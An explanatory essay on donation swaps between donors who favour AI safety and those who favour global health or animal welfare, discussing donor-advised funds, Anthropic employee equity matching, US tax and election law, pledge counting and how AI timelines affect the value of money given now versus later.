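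Dave has to trust Manifund instead. According to *Notice 2017-73* (2017) from the IRS, the US tax authority, anyone who deducts a gift to a DAF must have a written statement that the organisation running the fund has exclusive legal control of the money. Dave could recommend a sale and a charity, but he couldn't insist on either. Manifund described its system only as "DAF-like", but it would probably count as a DAF in law, because the definition covers any account that a charity owns and tracks by donor if the donor expects to advise on how the money is used.

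The share price plays the same role as *k* in a promise, but a private company has no agreed share price. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* calculated that Anthropic's board valued a share at about $71.43 on 30 September 2026. Nine days later, the indicative price on a private market was $85.10. Dave's $100,000 would have bought 1,400 shares at the first price and about 1,175 at the second.

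### Why the proposal stalled

On 26 April 2025, Manifund wrote that the idea still seemed important but that Anthropic was not very interested and was doing "a different DAF thing". This may refer to the accounts that companies such as Daffy now offer Anthropic's staff. A donor-advised fund (DAF) lets employees donate shares and get the match, but it doesn't turn the shares into cash for charities while the company is private.

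Manifund probably couldn't have gone ahead alone, because a private company can control who holds its stock. OpenAI's staff, for example, had profit participation units instead of ordinary shares, and couldn't transfer them without the company's approval. CNBC's *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity* reported that OpenAI led staff to expect a chance to donate soon after a share sale, then kept postponing it because it wanted tight control over its list of owners. OpenAI allowed donations in November 2025, about 18 months late, and gave staff only a short time to decide, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

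In May 2025, Anthropic gave employees another way to raise cash by offering to buy back up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. This was a poor substitute for Manifund's plan because an employee who sold $25,000 of shares could give at most $25,000, before tax, while the equity swap would have given MATS four times as much.

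The fourfold figure applied only to early staff. If Alice's offer letter had come on or after 17 May 2024, when the lower match began according to Protos, she would have had to contribute $50,000.

Nobody appears to have completed a swap on Manifund's terms, but Anthropic's later share price shows how one would have turned out. Investors paid $5.61 a share in March 2025, adjusted for a later split. The price was $87.64 in late November 2026, so the shares Dave bought for $100,000 would have been worth about $1.56 million, though he might still have been waiting for permission to sell them.

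Alice would probably have regretted the deal, though she could not have known in April 2025 that the shares would do so well. Under the logarithmic function, the swap would have been the better choice only if AI safety funding had grown more than 15.6-fold since 2025 by the time she could give away the shares' value. If 30% of the value of employees' shares and the match goes to AI safety over five years, annual funding will be about 11 times the 2025 total, which is below that threshold. If half goes there over three years, annual funding will be about 25 times the 2025 total, enough to have made the swap better.

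Anthropic's public offering removes most of the reason for the swap. Dave can now buy shares on the stock exchange, and Alice will be able to give away most of hers in 2027. Donating the shares is usually better for her than selling them first. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* explains that people who donate shares after a public offering can deduct their full market value and avoid tax on the gain, an advantage that worries some members of Congress. An equity swap would still make sense for employees of AI companies that remain private, if their employers agreed to it.

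### Money that only some groups can take

Once Alice has put shares into a DAF, she can give the proceeds to research charities but not to a candidate or a group that mainly lobbies. A DAF can also pay an organisation that isn't a public charity if the money is for a charitable purpose and the fund's operator supervises how the organisation spends it. General support for lobbying would not qualify.

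This matters to donors who think political spending is the best use of their money. The donor who regretted putting savings into a DAF had come to think so, and another reader suggested a swap. Someone with unrestricted cash would give it to a lobbying group the DAF holder supports, and the DAF holder would send the same amount to a 501(c)(3) charity the other person likes. Both gifts can be made at the same time, and the swap works even if the two donors agree on everything.

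Equal sums would usually be unfair, because the person with cash gives up a tax deduction. Suppose Bob pays tax at a rate *t* and doesn't care about the lobbying group. A gift of $1 to it costs him as much as a deductible gift of 1/(1 − *t*) dollars. Suppose also that Alice thinks a dollar for lobbying does *m* times as much good as a dollar for the best charity her DAF can fund. They can agree on any number of DAF dollars per dollar of Bob's that lies between

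1/(1 − *t*) and *m*.

At a tax rate of 30%, Bob needs at least $1.43 from Alice's DAF for each dollar he gives. At 10% he needs only $1.11, so a retired person with a low income makes a better partner than a well-paid programmer.

Anthropic's match makes such a swap especially attractive. An early employee could give up $1,000 of shares, swap the resulting $4,000 of charitable money at a ratio of 1.43, and get about $2,800 to a lobbying group. But she would be using matched, tax-free charitable money to obtain a donation that neither the match nor a DAF can make, and the tax authorities might well object.

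### Giving by comparative advantage

In economics, people have a comparative advantage in whatever they can do at the lowest cost compared with others. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum applies the idea to a nearly retired American couple who plan to give away at least half of their wealth. They are most excited about GiveWell's global health charities, fairly excited about animal welfare and not excited about AI safety. The writer, a friend of theirs, thinks they are nevertheless unusually well placed to fund AI safety:

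- They have cash now, and some AI safety groups would give up several dollars in two years' time for one today.
- They don't work for an AI company, so groups such as METR can accept their money.
- Their tax rate is low, so they lose little by making gifts they can't deduct.
- Both are US citizens and can each give the legal maximum to several candidates for Congress.

The writer personally estimates that donors like these may now have opportunities at least ten times as cost-effective as those AI company staff or institutions can fund next year. The estimate depends on how much one values AI safety.

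The source of a donation can affect a charity's tax status. A charity that has to show broad public support can generally count one person's gifts only up to 2% of its total support. If that total is $1 million, another $10,000 from someone who has already given $20,000 adds almost nothing to the amount the charity can count, while $10,000 from a new donor counts in full.

The writer proposes that donors, without making deals, each fund whatever they are best placed to fund. They would see themselves as responsible for a share of everything the movement achieves, rather than for a particular sum that reached GiveWell. Suppose the couple give $10,000 to METR instead of GiveWell, and an Anthropic employee who would have given $10,000 to her second-choice AI safety group gives it to GiveWell. GiveWell still receives $10,000, and METR receives money it could not have taken from the employee.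 If METR can do more with it than the second-choice group, AI safety is better off.

The plan fails if the employee doesn't do her part. GiveWell then has $10,000 less, and the couple have funded a cause they don't care much about. In a swap, Bob has a named person who owes him something, but here the couple would have to rely on a general habit among strangers, and they could never tell whether any particular gift to GiveWell was a response to theirs. A commenter on the post thought it was hard to get people to choose between causes. In another reply, someone suggested that the couple fund a fundraising group such as One for the World, which might raise more for GiveWell's charities than they could give themselves. That would suit their values much better.

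### Groups that refuse AI company money

The couple's independence from AI companies is valuable to METR because METR tests those companies' products. The writer on comparative advantage warned that a deal with another donor might violate the spirit of the rules at groups like METR. If an Anthropic employee promises the couple $15,000 for GiveWell in exchange for their $10,000 gift to METR, the employee will have paid for a gift that METR's accounts show as coming from two retired people.

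A junior employee might fall outside METR's written policy, though METR has been stricter in practice. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism's ban covers every Anthropic employee, so a swap would more clearly defeat the ban's purpose.

Even if the group doesn't know about the employee when it receives the money, she could influence it by revealing herself later or hinting that more money depends on good results. If a journalist discovered the arrangement, readers would have reason to wonder who else was secretly paying for METR's work. The donors could tell the group about the swap before giving. If they expect it to refuse the money once it knows, they shouldn't go ahead.

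An equity swap on Manifund's terms is more transparent, since Alice directs the cash under her own name. For the same reason, it wouldn't let her fund a group that refuses donations from people like her.

### Contributions to political campaigns

The US federal election statute *Contributions in name of another prohibited* (U.S. Code, 2014) bars anyone from making a contribution in another person's name, knowingly letting someone use their name for one, or knowingly accepting a contribution made this way. The regulation *Contributions in the name of another; cash contributions* (eCFR) gives the example of a person who passes on someone else's money without telling the campaign where it came from.

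If Alice asks Bob to give $3,000 to a candidate and secretly pays him back, both of them break the law. In *Contributions in the Name of Another are Strictly Prohibited* (2014), the Federal Election Commission warns that reimbursing a contributor can lead to large civil penalties and jail. It adds that these cases sometimes involve a person who has already given a campaign the maximum and gives more through somebody else. A campaign that discovers such a contribution must either return it to the true source, if it knows who that is, or pay it to the US Treasury or certain other recipients.

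The law is less clear on political swaps without reimbursement. Suppose Alice has reached her limit for a candidate, and Bob contributes his own money in exchange for her gift to a malaria charity. Alice hasn't given Bob any money, so the case doesn't exactly match the regulation's examples. But she has paid for a contribution that she couldn't legally make herself, and a prosecutor could argue that she was the true contributor. People who discuss donation swaps on the Effective Altruism Forum generally treat all political swaps as illegal. One thread for arranging tax swaps also includes a request not to get around limits on who can donate or rules on public reporting. Donors would be foolish to risk a political swap, since the possible penalties include jail.

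These rules apply to contributions to candidates and political committees. They don't cover an ordinary gift to an advocacy group for lobbying, unless the donors intend the group to pass the money on to a campaign.

### Gifts made in return for something

A US donor who gets something in return for a gift can normally deduct only the part of the payment that exceeds the value of what they received. In the IRS's example, a charity sells a $1,000 ticket to an event that is worth $100 to the buyer, who can deduct $900.

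In a donation swap, Alice, not the charity, gives Bob something in return for his donation. The problem is most serious if he can take her later payment himself, as Grilo can under his agreement with Colbourn. An American with that right would struggle to claim a full deduction, because the right has an obvious cash value. If Bob can only choose which charity Alice pays, it is much harder to say what he has received, and there appears to be no official ruling. One person who had just completed a same-time tax swap said they were not giving legal advice that such swaps are acceptable.

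An American court is more likely to enforce Alice's promise if Bob gave his money in exchange for it. But the more clearly the contract shows an exchange, the harder it is for Bob to tell the tax authorities that he made a gift. For this reason, the writer on comparative advantage warned that an enforceable deal might conflict with donative intent, the intention to give without getting something back.

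If Bob pays tax at 30%, losing the deduction would raise the lowest ratio he could accept from 1.33 to 1.90, because a gift that costs him $7,000 after tax would send only $7,000 to AI safety instead of $10,000. Alice could still accept 1.90 if she put the chance of having to pay at 50% and valued later money as much as present money, but not if she could borrow from a bank at a real rate of 9%. This problem doesn't arise if Bob wouldn't get a deduction anyway.

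### Paying a promise from a donor-advised fund

Alice may want to repay Bob from her donor-advised fund, particularly if it holds shares she can't sell until 2027. Federal tax rules differ depending on how she repays him.

| How Alice pays | Position |
|---|---|
| Her DAF pays Bob himself | Prohibited |
| Her private foundation pays what she is legally bound to give | Ordinarily prohibited as self-dealing |
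| Her DAF pays a charity to which she made a pledge | Allowed for now, under three conditions |
| Her DAF pays a charity because of her promise to Bob | No specific guidance |

The operator of a donor-advised fund owes a 20% penalty tax on a grant to an individual, and managers who knowingly agreed to the grant owe 5%, according to the Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966* (2026). A separate tax applies if a grant gives the donor who recommended it "more than an incidental benefit". Withers' *How donors advisors grantees of donor advised funds may be impacted* gives the rate as 125%.

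The IRS said in 2017 that a DAF can pay a pledge its donor has made to a charity, mainly because fund operators can't easily tell a binding pledge from a statement of good intentions. The operator must not mention the pledge when it makes the grant, and the donor must not get any other significant benefit from the grant or claim a second deduction for it. Donors can rely on this rule until further guidance appears, whether or not the charity could have enforced the pledge.

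But Alice made her promise to Bob, and the 2017 answer covers only pledges to the charity that receives the grant. In the same document, the IRS rejected a suggestion that a DAF should be able to pay the deductible $900 of the $1,000 ticket. The donor could have paid that amount directly and deducted it, but the IRS reasoned that the grant would relieve the donor of a cost. The same argument could be used against Alice, because if she owes Bob's charity $15,000 and her DAF pays, the grant saves her $15,000. A 125% tax on that would be $18,750.

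Alice could reasonably reply that a ticket buyer gets an evening out, while all of her $15,000 goes to charity and she gets nothing for herself. The IRS also accepts DAF grants that meet a donor's pledge, even though they save the donor money. Her position is weaker if Bob's part of the swap was a gift to a lobbying group, because she would have used charitable money to obtain something her DAF couldn't fund.

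Alice could instead pledge the $15,000 to the charity itself. That would bring her closer to the 2017 answer, but it would still be unclear whether Bob's gift to AI safety counts as another benefit to her. Bob would also have to rely on the charity to enforce the pledge, and courts in some states would not allow it to.

Manifund's equity swap raises a smaller version of the same question. Money can pass from one DAF to another without incurring the tax on improper grants, and neither Alice nor Dave can take any of it out for personal use. But they would be exchanging control over assets of uncertain value, which no published ruling seems to address.

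Clearer rules don't seem to be close. ArentFox Schiff's *IRS and Treasury Release 2025-2026 Guidance Plan* reports that the government dropped its planned regulations on prohibited DAF benefits from its list of priorities. In May 2026, the Council on Foundations (2026), which represents grantmaking organisations, was still asking for a first draft of them. If Alice has enough cash, she can avoid the uncertainty by paying Bob's charity from her salary and keeping her DAF for grants she hasn't promised to anyone.

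## What each donor gives up by committing future money

Even if every step is legal and both donors keep their word, a swap limits what they can do later. Alice gives up control of money she has not yet earned. Bob's cause goes without his donation until she pays, and some of the work it could have done in the meantime can't be done later.

### The later payer's loss of flexibility

Alice is most likely to regret her promise if AI advances more slowly than she expected, because AI safety groups may then still need money when her payment is due. Suppose she thinks two futures are equally likely (the figures here are invented). In the fast one, AI causes a catastrophe before 2031 and she never pays. In the slow one, dangerous AI is still a few years away in 2031, and she owes $15,000 for the $10,000 Bob gave in 2026.

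A dollar given in 2026 does one unit of good in the fast future but only 0.4 units in the slow one, because much of the work it pays for is out of date before it matters. A dollar given in 2031 does 0.8 units in the slow future, because by then the most important years are just ahead.

| | Fast future | Slow future | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by Bob's $10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
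| Good Alice could have done with $15,000 in 2031 | 0 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Net result for Alice | +10,000 | −8,000 | +1,000 |

Alice is right to agree, but if she ever has to pay, the swap will have been a mistake by her own values. The highest ratio she can offer is 1.75, so the ratio of 2 that Colbourn gave Grilo would be too high for her. A 2031 dollar is worth 0.4 units to her when averaged over both futures, and this average already accounts for the catastrophe. If she also halved it because she has only a 50% chance of paying, she would count the catastrophe twice and get a limit of 3.5.

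In a third possible future, advanced AI arrives by 2031 and goes well. AI safety groups might then have little use for more money, so Alice would give up less by paying Bob.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simple model of how quickly to spend on AI safety. If the median date for AGI is a decade away, the best plan in the model is to spend 5% of the budget each year for ten years, then 1–2% a year if AGI still hasn't appeared. Ignoring investment returns, about 60% of the money is left after the first decade. A swap would commit some of that reserve in advance. But in this model, money left over after AGI arrives also has value. In an earlier version, where the only goal was to prevent extinction, the best plan was to spend much faster, sometimes using up the whole budget. A donor like Alice, who mainly fears extinction, may find the earlier version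 more relevant.

Another model on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a rough idea of what the freedom to change plans is worth. A funder who changes from near certainty in short timelines to near certainty in medium ones does 20% more good by switching to the best spending plan for the new forecast. The gain is 40% for a change in the opposite direction. Small changes in the forecast barely affect the best plan. Alice would therefore lose most from a swap if she later changed her mind completely about timelines, and she would lose only on the money she had promised.

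She can limit that loss by promising only a small part of her future giving. If she expects to donate $60,000 between 2031 and 2035, a $15,000 debt leaves her free to direct three-quarters of it. She could also let Bob choose the charity when the payment is due, as Grilo can. If Bob shares her worries by then, he can choose an AI safety group, and she will have lost very little.

### What global health misses in the meantime

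Bob's minimum ratio depends partly on how much more good his money could do now than later. The 2025 cuts to US foreign aid showed how urgent some needs can be. The US government had been spending about $12–15 billion a year on global health when it froze payments and ended many projects.

US funding cuts threatened campaigns that give young children preventive malaria medicine during the rainy season, and money that arrives after the season is too late to prevent that season's cases. GiveWell paid for preparations in six countries and for part of the campaign in one of them (GiveWell 2025). It thinks some campaigns might not have happened without this support. US funding returned in time for the others, but they might not have been ready to use it without the preparations. Earlier, GiveWell had filled the most urgent gaps in five countries for only about $3 million.

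If Bob thinks a dollar does 1.5 times as much good for global health in 2026 as in 2031, and sees a 90% chance that the swap will cause the later payment, he needs a ratio of at least 1.67. At the same 90% chance, a ratio of 1.42 would match a 5% real return over five years.

But the $3 million is weak evidence of what another $10,000 from Bob would have done. GiveWell already had the money for those preparations, so his donation would probably have paid for the least urgent project it could still afford. Of the $418 million GiveWell granted in 2025, about $53 million went directly to urgent needs created by the cuts.

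The worst needs may also come later. In GiveWell's *New podcast episode* (2025), recorded that April, staff expected the largest gaps to appear after the immediate disruption, because forecasts suggested that US global health aid might fall by about half in the 2026 fiscal year. In its review of 2025, GiveWell still thought its best opportunities might lie ahead. This gives Bob a reason to keep some money available instead of committing it to a swap. If an emergency occurs in 2028, he can sell investments and donate at once, but he can't make Alice pay before 2031. He could ask for the right to demand early payment at a lower ratio, though she may not have earned the money by then.

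### Short timelines also favour giving to global health soon

Bob thinks AGI is far away, but an early payer who prefers global health and shares Alice's timelines has a stronger reason to fund global health now. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum divides donations to such causes into fast and slow ones. Pain relief helps immediately but briefly, while education raises earnings for decades. If everyone is either dead or rich soon after AGI arrives, education loses most of its benefit. A donor with short timelines should therefore spend somewhat sooner and put more into fast projects.

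The writer endorses this only weakly and built the accompanying model as an illustration. One commenter thought it almost a parody for a funder who believes AGI is imminent to pay for quick improvements in welfare instead of trying to influence what happens. Another pointed out that if AGI goes well, keeping people alive until it arrives could be extremely valuable, which might make it worth buying cheap mosquito nets that last only a year.

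This example uses invented figures for a malaria donor who takes short AI timelines seriously. It assumes that malaria donations will no longer be needed if AI goes well, and that someone saved in 2026 loses most of the benefit if a catastrophe follows.

| Situation in 2031 | Chance | Good done by a 2026 dollar | Good done by a 2031 dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI yet | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Advanced AI has gone well | 25% | 1 | 0 |
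| Catastrophe | 25% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.775 | 0.5 |

A later dollar does about 65% as much good as one today, so this donor needs at least $1.72 later for each dollar given today, again assuming a 90% chance that the later payment is made and wouldn't have happened without the swap. The higher minimum makes it harder to reach terms with Alice, even though the two donors agree completely about AI.

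### What a later dollar is worth if AI goes well

Alice has to pay even if advanced AI has made the world far richer. Suppose she shares the malaria donor's forecast, and thinks AI safety money will be as useful in 2031 as it is today if advanced AI hasn't arrived, but useless if it has arrived and gone well. She can then offer a ratio of up to 2, so they can agree on anything between 1.72 and 2. If advanced AI has gone well, she would be handing over money that neither of them has much use for, so they could excuse her from paying in that case without changing either donor's limit.

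This result depends on what AI does for poor countries. AI might cure malaria and make every government rich enough to distribute the cure. Or it might mainly enrich the owners of AI companies while poor countries lose export earnings, in which case donations from rich countries could do more good than they do today. If a dollar in the good future did 1.5 times as much for global health as one in 2026, the malaria donor's minimum would fall to 1.42, the ratio that matches investing.

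Alice's limit similarly depends on how much she would value money in the good future. If she agrees with MacAskill about saving money for an intelligence explosion, she will still want money in that future. If she values a dollar there as much as a dollar today, her highest ratio falls from 2 to 1.33, which is too low for the malaria donor on either assumption.

Forecasts for farmed animals differ even more. *The future will be weirder than that* argues that factory farming won't survive transformative AI, because a superintelligence would change the world too radically. If so, a payment for cage-free campaigns after such a change would be worthless. Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare grantmaking, described two views in Open Philanthropy's 2023 newsletter *What could AI mean for animals?* Optimists expect AGI to make factory farming obsolete, while pessimists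 fear it will make today's disregard for farmed animals permanent. Bollard was pessimistic about the near term and somewhat more hopeful about the longer run.

Even in the pessimistic case, a later dollar may be no more useful. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near term AGI* gives the example of an AI system that treats animal protein as the best kind. It might find ways to farm animals more intensively, or replace cows with fish because fish convert feed into food more efficiently. If such systems spread across millions of farms before campaigners could respond, later money would arrive too late to influence the values built into them. One commenter on the post expected many current campaign methods to stop working in a transformed world, and wanted advocates to use the proven ones as quickly as possible.

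An animal donor who accepts this argument should demand a high ratio or refuse to swap. But the same post lists general AI safety work among the things that might help animals most, since animals would probably suffer in most human catastrophes too. An animal donor who agrees with that can accept a lower ratio. Short timelines can therefore raise or lower the minimum ratio an animal donor should accept.

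### Farmed animals up to 2028

Grilo's payment is due in January 2028, so the shorter-term value of animal donations matters more to him. He relied on Bollard's forecast that the value of an extra dollar in farm animal welfare would "only decrease slightly, if at all" by then.

There is now a reason to expect a larger decrease in the value of an extra dollar. Bollard (2026) reports in *The AI Windfall* that people recently made rich by AI had already given tens of millions of dollars that year to help farmed animals, and that many planned to give much more. He thinks the movement may soon lack talent and good plans more than money. He did not publish a new figure for an extra dollar's value.

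With a ratio of 2 and a 90% chance of payment, Grilo did better to swap than to give to animals in 2024 as long as a dollar given to animals in 2028 does at least 56% as much good as one given in 2024. Under the logarithmic function, which is a rough guide, this holds if total funding grows by no more than 80%. In comments on *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, someone who funds farmed animal work put the movement's budget at about $250 million a year. Starting from that figure, annual funding would have to exceed $450 million by 2028 for Grilo's choice to look wrong. The tens of millions that Bollard reports are not enough, though the larger gifts he expects could be.

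Another commenter there thought most of the value of farmed animal welfare work came from the first $20–40 million a year, and saw few good uses for more. If so, Grilo's cause lost little by going without his €10,000 in 2024, but €20,000 in 2028 won't do much for it either. The funder disagreed, and expected that extra donations would still affect several animals per dollar. Many important countries have fewer than five people working on corporate campaigns, and only about 2,000–3,000 people worldwide work full-time on farmed animal welfare. The movement therefore seems to have room to grow, though these figures don't measure how much good a larger one would do per dollar.

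Losing Bob's donation may hurt an individual charity more than it hurts the charity's cause. Bollard explained in May 2024, in answers to readers of Tremlett's *What’s a view you hold most EA-minded animal advocates would disagree with?*, that Open Philanthropy limits the share of a group's budget it will provide. A gift from someone else can therefore allow it to give that group more. If Bob withdraws his support, the group might also lose some of Open Philanthropy's money, although that money would go to other animal groups.

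Bollard also advises donors not to put all their wealth into AI shares, because their money will be most valuable if those shares crash and the new donations stop. This is a problem for an early payer whose partner plans to repay from AI shares or a salary at an AI company, because the partner would be least able to repay when the money would help animals most. A partner with a secure job outside technology would be a better match for an animal donor, even at a somewhat lower ratio.

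### Counting the gifts towards a pledge

A donor who has promised to give 10% of their income has to decide whether a swap counts towards that pledge. According to *What organisations or charities ‘count’ towards a giving pledge?*, Giving What We Can lets members choose any organisation they sincerely believe offers the most effective way to improve the lives of others. It thinks gifts made for other reasons, such as a personal connection, shouldn't count. Bob doesn't believe that AI safety groups are the most effective, so a strict reading excludes his gift. On a looser reading, the gift could count because he believes giving to them is the most effective way to help global health.

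Grilo didn't count his payment to PauseAI towards his pledge. That was the cautious choice, especially as he had kept the right to receive the repayment himself, which made his payment look more like a loan. But not counting a swap can be expensive. If Bob earns $100,000 and gives $10,000 through a swap, he has to donate another $10,000 that year to keep a 10% pledge.

Alice can't count Bob's donation towards her Giving What We Can pledge. The organization's *Does volunteering count towards my giving pledge?* limits the pledge to money that the donor gives personally. *How to count matched donations for GWWC pledge* notes that its guidance also excludes matching gifts from a member's employer. Bob's donation is similar to an employer's match because Alice prompts it but the money comes from someone else.

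The simplest consistent rule is for each donor to count only their own money, in the year they give it to a charity. If Bob gives $10,000 and Alice gives $15,000, they count $25,000 between them, which is what the charities received. If Bob also counted Alice's payment as the result of his gift, they would count $40,000.

Even with the swap, Alice could break her pledge by giving nothing until 2031, because Giving What We Can asks members to donate regularly and not to build up a "donation debt" over many years. *5 things you've got wrong about the Giving What We Can Pledge* allows a member to skip a year if they are serious about making up for it within the next few. Alice hopes to give more in 2031 but thinks she may not be alive to do it, so she should keep up her ordinary donations until then. As of December 2025, none of the pledge questions in Giving What We Can's *Frequently Asked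 Questions* concerned donation swaps, so a member who wants to count one toward the pledge should ask before signing.

### Paying for work one thinks useless or harmful

If Bob thinks AI safety work is useless, he can still fund it in exchange for a larger donation to global health. The earlier conditions for his lowest ratio already assume that he places no value on the work. If he thinks it does harm, he needs a higher ratio. Suppose he thinks each dollar does as much harm as 20 cents could do good for his own cause in 2028. With Grilo's investment returns, he then needs an expected $1.40 donated to his cause for each dollar he gives, instead of $1.20. At a 90% chance of payment, that raises his lowest ratio from 1.33 to 1.56.

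Such a donor need not be hostile to safety. Bob might expect AI to cure diseases, and conclude that a successful campaign to pause its development would lead to more deaths. Someone who supports the aims of AI policy work might still worry that clumsy lobbying will turn politicians against it. One commenter in the farmed animal dispute thought political work was the main area of AI safety that could use more money well, but worried that it might backfire.

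Some people also think it is wrong to pay for serious harm, whatever ratio they are offered. Ord's test allows for this, because a person's moral view can include rules as well as results. A donor who is only uneasy could agree to fund safety research but not campaigning, as long as the later payer values the research enough.

Alice should think about this too, because Bob may not choose his charity until the payment falls due. Colbourn didn't make his agreement depend on Grilo's choice, but a more cautious donor in Alice's position could ask for a list of acceptable charities or the right to veto any she considers harmful.

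### Simpler choices

A donor can get some of the benefits of a swap without finding a partner. The table compares the main options for moving money towards AI safety now.

| Choice | Extra money for AI safety now | Effect on global health now | Freedom to change plans later | Needs a partner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gives this year's donation to AI safety | None | None | Full | No |
| Alice front-loads her savings | Up to what she has saved | None | She can redirect later income, but not the savings | No |
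| Bob gives this year's donation to global health | None | None | Full | No |
| Bob splits his donation between the causes | Part of his donation | Loses that part | Full | No |
| Alice and Bob swap | Bob's donation | Loses Bob's donation | Alice owes a fixed sum, and Bob has to wait for it | Yes |

Alice gives up less flexibility by front-loading than by swapping, because she doesn't owe anyone money if AI develops slowly. She may have less to give later, but she can still choose where it goes. For Bob, giving to global health now is the safest choice, since the money can help people before AI changes anything and he doesn't have to trust Alice, but he gives up the chance of a larger donation later.

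A donor who is unsure which cause is better may prefer to split their donations, to avoid the risk of giving everything to the wrong one. But splitting rarely does as much good on average as giving everything to the cause that seems better, because an individual's gift is usually too small to change how useful the next dollar is.

Someone who cares about both AI safety and global health can also, in effect, swap with themselves by funding one cause before the other. Suppose a donor plans to give $10,000 a year for ten years. Splitting each year's money equally gives each cause $50,000 by the end. The donor could instead give everything to AI safety for the first five years and everything to global health for the next five. Each cause still gets $50,000, but after five years AI safety has received $50,000 instead of $25,000, while global health has received nothing.

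This has the same drawback for global health as an ordinary swap, and the donor may never make the later gifts. But if a malaria campaign suddenly needs money in the third year, or AI safety groups still need it in the sixth, the donor can change the plan without breaking a promise.
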